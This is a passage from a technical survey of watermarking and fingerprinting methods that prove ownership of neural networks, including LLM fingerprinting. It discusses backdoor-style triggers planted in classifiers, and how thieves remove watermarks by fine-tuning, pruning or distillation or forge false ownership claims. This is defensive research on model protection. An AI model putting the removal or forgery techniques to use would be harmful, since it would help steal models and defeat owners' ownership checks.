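The models watermarked from the start kept roughly the same success rate under all four methods. Those watermarked late never did better, and on CIFAR-100 the last method removed much of their watermark.

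Marking a model early gives the owner an advantage over a thief who adds a second watermark to a stolen copy. Adi and colleagues trained 100 new pairs into a marked model and then fine-tuned it. The original pairs survived, but the success rate on the new ones dropped considerably. *T2S* (2026), which describes a method for making watermarks survive extraction, also reports that its final stage of fine-tuning gives a more robust watermark when the model has already learned the pairs.

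The test becomes harder when a thief adapts the model to a new task. Adi and colleagues retrained their CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models on another image collection, STL-10, then put the original output layer back for the test. The models still gave the owner's label for 72% and 62% of the secret images. When they retrained an ImageNet model on CIFAR-10, the figure was 24%, still far above chance for a model with 1,000 original classes. But swapping the output layer requires access to the suspect's weights, so this is no longer black-box verification.

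Later tests gave different results on how well models retain these pairs after further training. Hu and colleagues marked 20 models with Adi and colleagues' method and fine-tuned them on 20% of the original training data. They set the watermark test so that at most one in 20 unmarked models would pass. Only 20% of the fine-tuned CIFAR-10 models passed, along with 40% of the CIFAR-100 models and 75% of those trained on a third image collection. In Poursiami and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, conventional networks still matched at least 49.7 of the 50 pairs on average after further training on clean data.

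How strongly the model was fine-tuned may explain some of this. Adi and colleagues fine-tuned with the final, smallest step size from the original training, a hundredth of the initial one. A thief who takes larger steps changes the weights more and may remove more of the watermark. Their results are good evidence that the pairs survive a customer's routine fine-tuning, but weaker evidence that they survive someone determined to remove them.

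Further training on clean data turned the prototypes of one error-correcting hyperdimensional model by 8 to 24 degrees on average, but the model still matched at least 42.3 of the 50 secret pairs. Poursiami and colleagues explain that the pairs survive because the corrections follow the directions of ordinary inputs, which are nearly perpendicular to those of the secret inputs. A deep network has less of this protection because fine-tuning can also change its earlier layers, and therefore the activations that the secret inputs produce.

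### Marking a model without its training data

Some owners have the finished model but not its training data, perhaps because they bought the model or the data is confidential. Training on the watermark pairs alone could damage the model's ordinary answers, so these owners need a substitute for the training data.

Yu, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Safe and Robust Watermark Injection with a Single OoD Image*, get everything from one photograph, such as a busy street scene. They crop, rotate and recolour it to make a large set of small patches, none of which belongs to the task distribution, and stamp a trigger on 10% of them. Then they minimize

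sum of L(f(x), f₀(x)) over the plain patches + sum of L(f(Γ(x′)), t) over the stamped patches,

where f₀ is the original model, Γ adds the trigger and t is the target class. The plain patches have no correct labels. The first term only requires the marked model to answer them as the original did, and this turns out to preserve most of its behaviour on real inputs.

On CIFAR-10, the marked model gave the target class for 95.66% of the stamped patches, against 4.87% for the unmarked model. Accuracy fell from 94.00% to 91.02%, a clearly larger drop than Adi and colleagues saw with the real training data. The model also applied the rule to images from outside the photograph, giving the target class for 97.68% of stamped CIFAR-10 test images, although the marking process had used no CIFAR-10 images. Not every trigger transfers this well. In a model for traffic signs, one trigger worked on 94.42%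 of the patches but only 13.29% of real signs.

Late marking is easier to undo, so Yu and colleagues add a safeguard for part of the training. Before each update, they look for the small change to the weights that would most increase the combined loss. They then update the weights to reduce the loss even with that change in place, so that a thief has to move the weights further to erase the watermark.

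They tested it by resetting the last layer and fine-tuning the whole model on 10% of the original training data. The success rate fell to 57.52% on stamped patches, and to 4.13% when they had planted the same trigger with real CIFAR-10 images. They attribute the difference to the distance between the patches and the thief's clean images, which makes fine-tuning less likely to disturb the watermark. But without the safeguard, the success rate on the patches was only 19.94%, so the choice of inputs explains only part of the gain.

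## Why an untrained model does not know the pairs

All the methods described so far adjust a network's weights until it gives the owner's labels. An ownership claim also requires that a network without this adjustment match the pairs no more often than expected by chance. Whether this holds depends heavily on how the owner chose the labels.

### What the task data leave open

Training on task data constrains a network only through its outputs on the training inputs. For example, the bottom right pixel is dark in every MNIST image, so training a linear digit classifier on MNIST leaves that pixel's weights at their random starting values, unless the developer uses weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Either way, the classifier's response to an input with a bright corner pixel does not depend on the label the owner has chosen for that input.

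In a deep network, however, strange images pass through the same layers as ordinary ones, so training on ordinary images changes the answers to both. Even so, many different functions fit the training data equally well. Snapp and Shamir (2021), in *Synthesizing Irreproducibility in Deep Networks*, note that models with the same architecture, settings and training data still give different predictions on individual unseen examples. They reproduced this with very simple artificial data and a single nonlinear element, and found that random starting weights and random ordering of the examples made the differences larger. If models disagree even about ordinary unseen inputs, the training data is unlikely to determine one particular answer to a picture of a shoe.

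If the owner draws each label uniformly at random from K classes, an unmarked model matches it with probability 1/K, whatever the model's biases. The draws are independent, so the number of matches among n inputs follows a binomial distribution with mean n/K. A model can be expected to beat this average only if its weights depend on the labels, and training on the pairs is the usual way to create that dependence.

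### How much a hundred labels say

A random label from ten classes carries log₂ 10, or about 3.32, bits of information, so 100 labels carry about 332 bits, roughly as much as 42 characters of plain text. An unmarked model should match about ten of the 100 labels, give or take three. The probability that it matches all 100 is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and the probability that it matches at least 95 is about 4 × 10⁻⁸⁸.

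A network that returns all 100 labels must therefore hold 332 bits about them in its weights. For a network that gets some of them wrong, Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives the minimum as

n · [log₂ K − H(e) − e · log₂(K − 1)],

where e is the share of labels it gets wrong and H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). A network that reliably matches 95 of the 100 needs at least 288 bits, and one that matches 50 needs at least 74. At ten matches, the minimum is zero. Neither the task data nor the random starting weights contain any of these bits, so a model that has them got them from the owner's pairs, directly or through another model.

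This calculation doesn't apply to a watermark with a single target class. If the owner labels 100 stamped digits "5", knowing one label gives all the rest, so the labels together carry only 3.32 bits and 100 matches are not independent. Jia and colleagues treat 1/K as a cautious upper limit on the false watermark rate, but that is a claim about how unmarked models behave, whereas the 10⁻¹⁰⁰ figure follows from the random draw alone.

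### Do honest models answer at random?

In their security proof, Adi and colleagues instead treat the model's answers as random. They assume that where the task defines no label, the model gives each of the K labels with probability 1/K over the randomness of training. They need this assumption because the proof has to cover a cheat, who may not choose his labels at random. To decide how many pairs an owner needs, they also treat the number of matches as binomial, which requires the model's answers to different inputs to be independent.

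Real networks don't spread random inputs evenly across classes. In *ChainMarks*, Choi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fed 10 million random inputs to a standard network trained on CIFAR-10. One class received 99.62% of them and five received none, whereas a uniform distribution would have put about a million in each of the ten classes. With a network trained on CIFAR-100, one class received 94.33% and 49 of the hundred received none. The researchers then kept generating inputs until the network chose one of those 49 classes. This took 11.5 million more on average, which puts the combined probability of all 49 at about 9 × 10⁻⁸, compared with 49% under a uniform distribution.

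These figures contradict independence between inputs, which matters for the security claim. They are still consistent with the assumption about single inputs, because that assumption concerns many training runs and the favoured class may differ from one run to the next. Suppose a cheat prepares 100 noise images, labels them all "frog", and later uses them to claim a stranger's CIFAR-10 model. If each class is equally likely to be the favoured one, he can still expect ten matches on average, as the proof requires. But he now has about a one in ten chance of matching nearly all 100, instead of the roughly 10⁻⁸⁸ chance he would have if the inputs were independent, and the rest of the time he matches almost none.

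An honest owner who draws labels at random doesn't have this problem. But because the labels are random, the 7 matches out of 100 on Adi and colleagues' unmarked CIFAR-10 model are weak evidence about the uniform assumption. A model that always gave the same answer would have matched about as many. To rule out the cheat, a judge has to check both when and how the claimant chose the labels.

A plausible explanation for the bias is that a network's predictions tend to approach a constant output as inputs get further from its training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found this pattern across eight datasets of images and text in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. The constant was roughly the best output the network could give without using the input. For a classifier, that means giving each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels.

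Kang and colleagues traced this to the size of the activations. A trained layer responds mainly to the few directions in which ordinary inputs vary. The activations of an OOD input lie partly outside those directions, so less of the signal gets through each layer, and the later layers depend increasingly on their biases, the constants they add regardless of the input. When Kang and colleagues calculated the output from these constants alone, the result was very close to the class shares.

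CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of images in each class, so the constant output should give every class nearly the same probability. A small difference would then be enough to make the same class the top prediction for almost every noise image, which may be what Choi and colleagues saw. With unbalanced training data, the top prediction would probably be the most common class in every model, and a cheat could guess it in advance. Kang and colleagues found exceptions, including adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause an error), and they don't claim to know exactly when the pattern holds.

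A network can also be very confident about a strange input. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks that use the ReLU function, R(z) = max(0, z). Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function plus a constant within each. If we multiply almost any input x by a growing number α, the result eventually stays within one region, where the logits have the form V(αx) + a. The gaps between the logits then grow linearly with α, and the probability of the leading class approaches 1.

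The theorem requires inputs of unlimited size, and Hein and colleagues note that it doesn't directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the flatter predictions that Kang and colleagues measured. A randomly drawn label has a 1/K chance of matching the model's answer however confident that answer is, so a confident answer isn't a sign of a watermark.

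In practice, the match rate of unmarked models should be measured. Lukas and colleagues tested 100 randomly generated sets of 100 watermark items on 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 models and 20 unmarked ImageNet models. The number of matches needed to rule out an unmarked model differed between the two datasets for some schemes, and for others it also depended on the scheme's settings.

### A network small enough to check by hand

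Jia and colleagues illustrate the argument with a network of three neurons. Its input is a pair of numbers, x₁ and x₂, each drawn evenly from between 0 and 1. The correct answer is 1 if x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1, and 0 otherwise. The owner's watermark is that the network should answer 1 whenever x₂ = −1, a value that the task never produces. The marked network computes

σ(R(x₁) + 2R(x₂) − R(x₂ + 2) + 1),

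where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. A positive score gives an output above 0.5, which counts as the answer 1.

On ordinary inputs, both x₂ and x₂ + 2 are positive, so R leaves them unchanged. The score is x₁ + 2x₂ − (x₂ + 2) + 1 = x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is positive exactly when the correct answer is 1. When x₂ = −1, the second term is 0 and the third is −1, so the score is x₁. The network therefore answers 1 for any x₁ above 0, as the owner wanted, even though x₁ + x₂ is at most 0.

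A thief now trains a copy on inputs between 0 and 1, using the marked network's answers as labels. Jia and colleagues give the result as

σ(0.96R(x₁) + 1.08R(x₂) − 1).

The scores show how close the two networks are on the task and how far apart they are on the watermark:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Score of the marked network | Score of the copy | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.5, 0.75), ordinary | 0.25 | 0.29 | 1 and 1 |
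| (0.3, 0.2), ordinary | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0 and 0 |
| (0.5, −1), watermark | 0.50 | −0.52 | 1 and 0 |
| (1, −1), watermark | 1.00 | −0.04 | 1 and 0 |

Even in the last row, the copy's best case, it outputs 0. On ordinary inputs, the two networks disagree only in a thin strip along the boundary, about 3% of the square the inputs come from.

The copy's failure doesn't come from its slightly different weights. Consider a whole family of networks,

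σ(R(x₁) + (1 + c)R(x₂) − cR(x₂ + 2) + 2c − 1),

one for each value of c. On ordinary inputs, c cancels out and every member computes x₁ + x₂ − 1 exactly. At x₂ = −1, the score is x₁ + c − 1. Setting c = 1 gives the marked network, while setting c = 0 gives a network that performs the task perfectly and answers 0 to every watermark input with x₁ below 1. No amount of ordinary data can tell them apart, because changing c has no effect on the training loss. A single watermark pair can, since its loss falls as c rises.

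Jia and colleagues add that training on watermark data updates only the third neuron, R(x₂ + 2), but by their own equation it also changes the weight on R(x₁). For the watermark input (0.5, −1), the marked network's output is σ(0.5) = 0.62, so the gradient on the score is 0.62 − 1 = −0.38. Multiplying this by each neuron's output gives the gradient for its weight, which is −0.19 for R(x₁), zero for R(x₂) and −0.38 for R(x₂ + 2). The weight on R(x₁) therefore changes half as much as the weight on R(x₂ + 2). The remark is correct only for the two neurons that take x₂ as input.

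The slip does little harm to the argument, because the x₁ neuron can't detect the watermark on its own. The third neuron outputs between 2 and 3 on every ordinary input, so it contributes to the task as well as the watermark, yet the watermark still disappears from the copy. On the thief's inputs, 2R(x₂) − R(x₂ + 2) equals the line x₂ − 2, and many other combinations of neurons and constants give the same line. The watermark depends on the outputs below x₂ = 0, where R(x₂) is zero but R(x₂ + 2) can still be positive, and the thief's data contain no inputs there.

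### Exceptions to "must be trained"

For a model to know the pairs, its weights must depend on them, but it need not have been trained on the exact query. A network that has learned a rule about a stamp, as Gu and colleagues' digit networks did, also applies it to stamped images it was not trained on.

An owner can also set the weights without training. Jia and colleagues chose the weights of their marked three-neuron network by hand, and the same approach works in the last layer of a larger network. Suppose a secret input produces the activations h, and the owner wants to raise the logit of the chosen class by a. Adding a·h/(h·h) to that class's weights, where h·h is the sum of the squared activations, raises the logit for the secret input by exactly a. This takes one calculation, while training would take many steps to approach the same result. For another input with activations h′, the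 logit changes by a·(h·h′)/(h·h), which is small if the two sets of activations have little in common.

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) mentions two such methods for large language models (LLMs). FPEdit edits localized pieces of a model's knowledge so that natural-language prompts identify the model, and EditMF edits the model without training. According to the paper, such methods can reduce the model's quality. An owner also has to apply them before release, so they can't be used for a model that is already in circulation.

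The argument can fail for a different reason if the chosen answers are correct, because a model can then learn to give them without training on the owner's pairs. Lukas and colleagues describe one such scheme, Frontier Stitching, in which the owner makes adversarial examples and trains the model to classify them correctly. Unmarked models should misclassify them. But developers often train models on adversarial examples of their own to make them more robust, and such a model may classify the owner's examples correctly without having seen them.

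### Fingerprints found in a finished model

The owner doesn't need to train the model if he chooses the label after seeing the model's answer. He feeds the finished model an unusual input, records the output, and keeps the two as a query-response pair. This is an intrinsic fingerprint. Since the model matches its own recorded answers by construction, the evidence comes only from how rarely other models give the same answers.

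If a fraction q of unrelated models would give the recorded answer, and a genuine copy always gives it, then a match provides log₂(1/q) bits of evidence. Drawing the label at random from ten classes sets q to 1/10, so a match provides 3.32 bits. For an intrinsic fingerprint, the owner has to measure q on other models. On an ordinary input, q will be close to 1 because every good model gives the correct answer.

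Owners therefore look for inputs on which their model behaves unusually, and adversarial examples are an obvious source. But some of these examples fool many models at once, a property called transferability. In 2018, Adi and colleagues objected to a watermark based on adversarial examples because nobody knew under what conditions they transfer. An intrinsic fingerprint needs examples that transfer to modified versions of the owner's model but not to anyone else's model.

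Hu, Jiang and colleagues search for such inputs near a model's decision boundary, the line where its preferred answer changes. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for the first token it acts like a classifier with one class for each token in its vocabulary. Their method, LLMPrint, picks two tokens at random and takes the instruction "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary". It then replaces tokens in an added suffix, one after another, until the model slightly prefers the first of the two. Part of the loss it minimizes is

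−log σ(z⁺ − z⁻) + α·|z⁺ − z⁻|,

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the preferred and the other token. The first term rewards a preference for the right token, and the second penalizes a large gap. With natural logarithms, the minimum for α below 0.5 is where σ(z⁺ − z⁻) = 1 − α. If α is 0.4, for example, the preferred token ends up with 60% of the probability that the two tokens share. An unrelated model's boundary runs elsewhere, so it may well prefer the other token.

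Another term keeps all other tokens from becoming more likely than the pair. Later training can still reverse the small preference between the two, so the owner has to count how many preferences survive across many prompts. Hu, Jiang and colleagues tested LLMPrint on variants of five models, 463 with further training and 230 with weights stored at lower precision. They report that it recognised most of the variants and almost never matched an unrelated model. The variants it missed tended to have lost a lot of general ability.

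Anyone who has a model, including someone who stole it, can run a search like this. Choi and colleagues describe attackers who assign random labels to a set of images, then optimise added noise until the stolen model gives those labels. The model then matches these pairs, although nobody trained it on them. The claimant must therefore fix the inputs as well as the labels before he has access to the model. Adi and colleagues use cryptographic commitments for this purpose.

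*Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that intrinsic fingerprints need no fine-tuning, do not affect the model's performance, and still work for a model that its owner has already released. Methods that read the weights identify copies almost perfectly, but methods that use only the model's answers are less reliable. The paper attributes this to the network's nonlinear functions, which discard information about the weights on the way to the output. Its method, ZeroPrint, replaces words in a query with others of similar meaning and estimates how sensitive the output is to these changes. On the paper's benchmark, ZeroPrint did better than earlier methods that use only answers.

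A harder comparison from September 2026, *Beyond QA Matching* (Zeng, Chen and Wu, 2026), gave less favourable results. It covered 34 openly available language models, 22 of which have a publicly documented direct parent. For each of the 22, a method had to pick the parent from up to 19 candidates, some of them close relatives. ZeroPrint picked correctly for 7 of the 22, and LLMmap, which also uses only generated text, for 5. Simply counting how often two models chose the same option in multiple-choice questions identified 14 parents, and REEF, which compares internal activations, identified 15.

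Zeng and colleagues' own method, BReF, found all 22. It asks 971 multiple-choice questions, each in its original form and in 13 fixed variants, and records how the probabilities of the four options change. To compare two models, it takes the 25 questions to which both respond most strongly and checks whether the probabilities change in similar directions. This requires 13,594 queries per model and an interface that reveals the probabilities. Zeng and colleagues also ran the rival methods themselves, so an independent replication would be useful.

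Even BReF has trouble distinguishing between close relatives. It always scored a parent-child pair higher than a pair from different families, but it scored a parent-child pair higher than other pairs of relatives only about 90% of the time. Zeng and colleagues say that the score alone does not prove descent or legal ownership. A similarity score also has no direction, so it can't show which of two models came first without other evidence, such as release dates.

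### Testing for the ordinary training data

The model has already learned from its owner's ordinary training data, which others may not have. In *Dataset Inference*, Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021) use this data instead of special pairs. They observe that every stolen copy contains knowledge from the owner's training set, however the thief obtained the copy, and test whether a suspect model treats those training examples differently from new examples of the same kind.

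Maini and colleagues measure the prediction margin, the distance between an example and the point at which the model's answer changes. Training pushes the decision boundary away from the examples it uses, so their margins tend to be larger. Maini and colleagues calculate the effect for a linear classifier whose inputs include D numbers that are pure noise, each with variance v. Training adds every training input, multiplied by its label of +1 or −1, to the weights. When the classifier then scores one of these inputs, it multiplies the input's noise by the copy of that noise in the weights, which adds Dv to the margin on average. The noise in a new example adds nothing on average, because training never added it to the weights.

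This signal is hard to detect in a single example. With m training examples, accidental overlaps between their noise scatter the margin by about v√(mD), so the signal is only √(D/m) times as large as the scatter. In an example from Maini and colleagues, D is 900 and m is 50,000, so this ratio is about 0.13, and a test of whether one particular example was in the training set would do little better than guessing at random. But the owner has the whole set and can average over all m examples. This shrinks the scatter by a factor of √m, so the signal becomes about √D, or 30, times as large as the scatter.

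Deep networks need a more elaborate procedure. If the owner can see the suspect model's weights, he calculates how far each example must move to reach each neighbouring class. If he can see only the labels it outputs, he uses a method called Blind Walk instead. A second model uses these distances to estimate whether each example was in the training set, and a statistical test combines the estimates. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and ImageNet, Maini and colleagues report detecting theft with more than 99% confidence after revealing as few as 50 training examples.

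The method doesn't change the model, but the owner needs training data that nobody else could have used. If a competitor lawfully trained a model on the same public images, that model would have the same traces. A positive result also doesn't show whether the suspect model's operator stole the model or the dataset.

| Method | Change to the model | Why an unrelated model should fail the test | What the owner gives up |
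| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained pairs | Training on the pairs, normally before release | The labels are random, or unlike what a model would normally answer | Extra training and possibly some accuracy |
| Direct editing | A calculated change to the weights before release | The same | Possibly some quality |
| Intrinsic fingerprint | None | Its decision boundaries lie elsewhere, which the owner must check on other models | Reliability when only text is visible, and a clear answer among close relatives |
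| Dataset inference | None | It has learned nothing from the owner's private data | The secrecy of some training examples, and any case built on public data |

The methods also differ in which kinds of theft they cover. Hu, Jiang and colleagues count a model as derived only if someone modified the original weights, so their results do not cover extraction, where a thief trains a copy from scratch on the model's answers. Dataset inference does cover extraction, because those answers depend on what the original learned from its training data. A trained watermark covers it only if the answers carry some trace of the secret pairs.

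## Why an ordinary watermark is lost when a copy is trained on the model's answers

A thief who extracts a model f trains a new network g by minimizing

sum of L(g(x), f(x)) over the thief's queries.

The queries are ordinary inputs without the trigger, so the sum has no term for any watermark pair and no training step moves the copy towards the owner's labels. The copy is trained almost like an unmarked model, except that its training labels come from the marked model.

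This exception matters only if the watermark changes the model's ordinary answers. If an unmarked model gave the same answer as the marked one to every query, the thief would get the same training set from either, and nothing in the copy could depend on which model he had queried. An ordinary watermark comes close to this case because the owner designs it to leave ordinary answers unchanged. Jia and colleagues observe that watermarks are easy to remove for the same reason that they reduce accuracy so little.

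A direct copy of the weights, by contrast, keeps the whole watermark.

### The measured loss

Jia and colleagues measured how much of the watermark was lost in six settings. They gave each model an ordinary watermark by training it to output one target class for the watermark inputs. They then had the model label its own training inputs, and trained a new network on those labels. The table shows five of the settings, with the false watermark rate already subtracted from the success rates. For CIFAR-10, they also used a ResNet, a deeper type of image network.

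| Task | Accuracy of marked model | Accuracy of copy | Watermark success on marked model | Watermark success on copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST digits | 99.03% | 98.79% | 99.98% | 0.31% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 90.48% | 89.80% | 98.76% | 8.96% |
| Spoken words | 98.11% | 97.30% | 98.67% | 3.55% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet | 91.64% | 91.05% | 75.60% | 5.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.82% | 81.62% | 19.90% | 7.83% |

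In the sixth setting, CIFAR-100, the copies had a success rate of 8.31%. The average for the copies across all six was 5.77%.

The MNIST result is the clearest, because the copy lost nearly all of the watermark but only 0.24 points of accuracy. The CIFAR-10 result is much weaker evidence, because the marked models had barely learned the watermark and their success rates varied by about 15 points, more than the drop from marked model to copy. The clothing copies' success rates also varied, by about 8 points around their average of 8.96%, so some of them probably kept a noticeable part of the watermark.

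Using the original training inputs may also have made the watermark easier to lose. A well-trained model answers most of them correctly, so the copy trains on nearly the same data as an unmarked model would. The model makes more mistakes on other inputs, and those mistakes could carry some trace of the watermark.

Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*, tested copies trained on separate data. They gave the owner one half of the training images and the thief the other half, and used three kinds of trigger. The marked models gave the owner's label for nearly 100% of the secret inputs. The copies gave it for the following shares, where random answers would give about 10%:

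| Trigger | Copy on MNIST | Copy on CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text stamped on task images | 9.6% | 8.1% |
| Fixed noise pattern | 8.5% | 3.4% |
| Abstract images | 8.6% | 20% |

The copies were at most 0.3 points less accurate than the marked models on MNIST and 3.7 points less accurate on CIFAR-10. The thief needed 20,000 to 30,000 queries for a network with more than a million weights. Molloy and colleagues had expected large models to need far more, based on an earlier estimate of about 100 queries per weight for a small network.

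Five of the six results are at or below chance. The sixth, for abstract images on CIFAR-10, is above it. If the owner assigns the labels at random, an unmarked model matches 20 or more out of 100 labels only about once in 500 tries. A weak trace of the watermark may have passed through the ordinary answers in this case, but one result out of six is limited evidence.

Shafieinejad and colleagues found that less accurate marked models passed on more of their watermark, and they describe one way a trace can still reach the copy. In their stamped-text scheme, a tenth of the training images carry the stamp and all of these have the same label, so that class makes up about 20% of the training labels instead of 10%. A model that hasn't learned the task well may favour this class in its ordinary answers too, and the copy then learns the same bias. This explanation doesn't fit the abstract images,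 whose labels were spread over all ten classes.

### When the trigger no longer matches

A copy could in principle keep a backdoor but respond to a different trigger. In *Defending against Model Stealing via Verifying Embedded External Features* (2021), Li, Zhu and colleagues looked for this in a CIFAR-10 model marked with the BadNets method, with a white square in the corner as the trigger. They simulated a thief who trains a copy without any of the original images. The trigger worked on 98.02% of stamped images in the marked model and 3.84% in the copy.

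They then searched each model for the pattern that would most reliably produce the target class. The marked model's pattern resembled the white square, but the copy's looked completely different. Li and colleagues conclude that the owner's trigger no longer matches the backdoor in the stolen model. But such a search finds some pattern in almost any network, including unmarked ones, so the result doesn't show that the copy has a backdoor.

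The copy was also poor, with an accuracy of 70.17% compared with 90.03% for the marked model. If its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would assign about 3.3% of the images from any other class to the target class. The remaining 3.84% is therefore close to what ordinary mistakes would produce. The experiment is consistent with Jia and colleagues' results, but theirs are stronger evidence because most of their copies still did the task well.

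Li and colleagues also compared a direct copy with five kinds of theft that involve further training. They tested each model on only ten images and calculated a p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong if the model had no watermark. The p-value was about 10⁻¹² for the direct copy but between 0.20 and 0.32 for the five kinds of theft, about the same as the 0.33 for an unrelated model. A test on ImageNet images gave the same pattern.

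One of the five was fine-tuning, where the thief starts from the owner's weights. The result differs from Adi and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, in which the watermark mostly survived. The watermark therefore stays in the copied weights only until the thief changes them enough, and how much is enough varies with the watermark and the training.

The stolen models may still contain some trace of the watermark that doesn't show in their answers. Li and colleagues trained a second classifier to examine how a suspect model's loss on stamped images changes with each of its weights. With it, the p-value for the BadNets watermark was 10⁻³ or lower for all five kinds of theft. The comparison doesn't include an unrelated model, so it doesn't show how often the test would wrongly flag an independently trained model. Li and colleagues found that a similar test, dataset inference, wrongly flagged three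 such models. The classifier also needs the suspect's weights, so it can't be used for black-box verification.

### Where a network keeps the trigger

Gu and colleagues looked inside marked networks to see whether the same neurons handle ordinary inputs and triggers. They examined the 16 filters in the first layer of their digit networks. Each filter is a small grid of weights that the network applies across the whole image to detect a local pattern. In the networks trained to read every stamped digit i as i + 1, they found filters dedicated to the trigger, whether it was a single bright pixel or a larger pattern.

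They found no such filters in the traffic-sign networks. They suggest this is partly because signs, and the stickers on them, appear at many sizes and angles in photographs, and a single small filter can't cover all these versions. The network may instead detect edges and patches of colour in its early layers and combine these in later layers to detect the sticker.

Activations in the last convolutional layer support this explanation. Gu and colleagues took the network that gives stamped signs a random wrong class and averaged the layer's activations separately over clean and stamped images. Three groups of neurons were active only when the sticker was present, and the sticker had no visible effect on the others.

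The same neurons still responded to the sticker after Gu and colleagues retrained the network on Swedish signs, because the retraining left the convolutional layers unchanged. An extracted copy has none of the original's layers, so it can't inherit a sticker detector this way.

Jia and colleagues looked for the same separation in a digit-recognition network with a single hidden layer of 32 neurons. The trigger was a white 3 × 3 pixel square in the corner of the image. They recorded how often each neuron was active for ordinary digits and for digits stamped with the trigger, and found that the two kinds of input activated different neurons. Fewer neurons responded to the stamped digits, probably because a white square is easier to recognise than a handwritten digit. They found the same result in a larger convolutional network.

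They also plotted a digit network's activations just before the output layer, reducing each input's activations to two numbers. The target class was "7". By the end of training, the network labeled both the stamped images and the real 7s as "7", but the two groups formed separate clusters, so the network had learned two different ways to reach that label.

Another plot suggests that the separation isn't complete. In a clothing classifier with an ordinary watermark, the clusters of unstamped images from the source and target classes were closer together than in an unmarked network, while distances between the other classes hardly changed. Learning the watermark had therefore slightly changed how the network represents ordinary images, at least for these two classes.

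Shafieinejad and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell marked MNIST networks from unmarked ones, using features that included the first layer's weights. When the watermark was stamped text, the classifier was correct for all 33 networks in the test. This shows that the watermark leaves a recognisable pattern in the network, but separate neurons may not be responsible, since small changes to many shared weights could also produce such a pattern.

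### Separate neurons and missing data

The lack of triggers in the thief's data is enough to explain why extraction removes the watermark. Jia and colleagues' introduction describes a marked model as roughly split into one set of parameters for the task and another for the watermark, which suggests that the watermark is lost because separate neurons hold it. But the loss doesn't require such a split. Their own two-input network loses its watermark in extraction even though the neuron that encodes it also helps with the task.

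A neuron that is inactive on all ordinary inputs leaves no trace in the thief's training data, because it doesn't affect the model's answers to those inputs. Suppose a digit network has a neuron that is active only when the bottom right pixel is bright. That pixel is dark in ordinary digit images, so a thief who queries the model with them gets the same answers whatever label the owner has attached to the neuron.

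Separate neurons can keep a watermark out of the ordinary answers, but the two-input network shows that they aren't necessary. The copy has its own neurons and learns only from the original's answers, so where the watermark is located in the original doesn't directly affect the copy.

Where the watermark sits in the network matters more when a thief has copied the weights. If the watermark depended entirely on neurons that ordinary images rarely activate, removing those neurons should remove it with little loss of accuracy. Hu and colleagues tested this with fine-pruning, which removes such neurons and then trains the network further. They tested two kinds of watermark, Adi and colleagues' abstract images and Molloy and colleagues' logos, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs. Every pruned model still passed the ownership test.

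After pruning with a different method, no model marked with logos passed on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, but 95% of those marked with abstract images passed on CIFAR-10 and 45% on CIFAR-100. Some of the neurons a watermark depends on are evidently in regular use. This is consistent with the activation plots, because those neurons can matter to the watermark alongside the ones that respond more often to the trigger.

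### An equally good representation without the watermark

Hu and colleagues prove a general result about triggers that never occur in ordinary data. Let X be an ordinary input with correct label Y, and X_w a watermark input with the owner's label Y_w. A representation S turns an input into the numbers from which the network computes its answer. The mutual information I(S(X); Y) measures how much we can learn about Y from these numbers, and it is zero if we can learn nothing.

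Their Proposition 2 assumes that the ordinary inputs and the watermark inputs don't overlap, except possibly on sets with probability zero. Then there is a representation S that makes I(S(X); Y) as large as possible and for which

I(S(X_w); Y_w) = 0.

Any representation that is optimal for the task can be changed to give the same output for every watermark input. Its outputs for ordinary inputs stay the same, so it is still optimal for the task. But with identical outputs, there is no way to tell which label the owner chose for each watermark input, so the watermark information is zero.

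The proposition shows only that such a representation exists. The marked model's own representation may be equally good for the task, and a particular removal method may not change it into the other one. In the idealised case where the marked model already fits the ordinary data perfectly, its loss on those data has no gradient towards the watermark or away from it. Further training on those data wouldn't remove the watermark from a direct copy, nor would a fresh copy acquire it by training on them. Fine-tuning a real network can still damage the watermark, because the ordinary loss is never exactly at its minimum and the same weights affect both ordinary and watermark inputs.

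The result also allows S to be any function, but a real network tends to give similar representations to similar inputs, so it may be unable to treat a stamped digit completely differently from an unstamped one. If all the watermark inputs have the same target class, Y_w is a constant and I(S(X_w); Y_w) is zero for every model, including a perfectly marked one, so the formula is informative only for watermarks with several labels, such as Adi and colleagues' abstract images. The same reasoning still works for a single-class watermark if the conclusion is about the model's answers. A model can be optimal for the task and give every stamped input a label other than the target.

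Hu and colleagues tested how often the watermark disappears in practice. Besides fine-tuning the marked models, they simulated a thief who uses the same 20% of the training data to train a copy on the model's answers (distillation). A pass rate of 5% in their ownership test is no better than chance.

| Watermark and dataset | Passed after fine-tuning | Passed after distillation |
| --- | --- | --- |
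| Abstract images, CIFAR-10 | 20% | 20% |
| Logos, CIFAR-10 | 5% | 10% |
| Abstract images, CIFAR-100 | 40% | 65% |
| Logos, CIFAR-100 | 0% | 20% |
| Abstract images, Caltech-101 | 75% | 50% |
| Logos, Caltech-101 | 80% | 55% |

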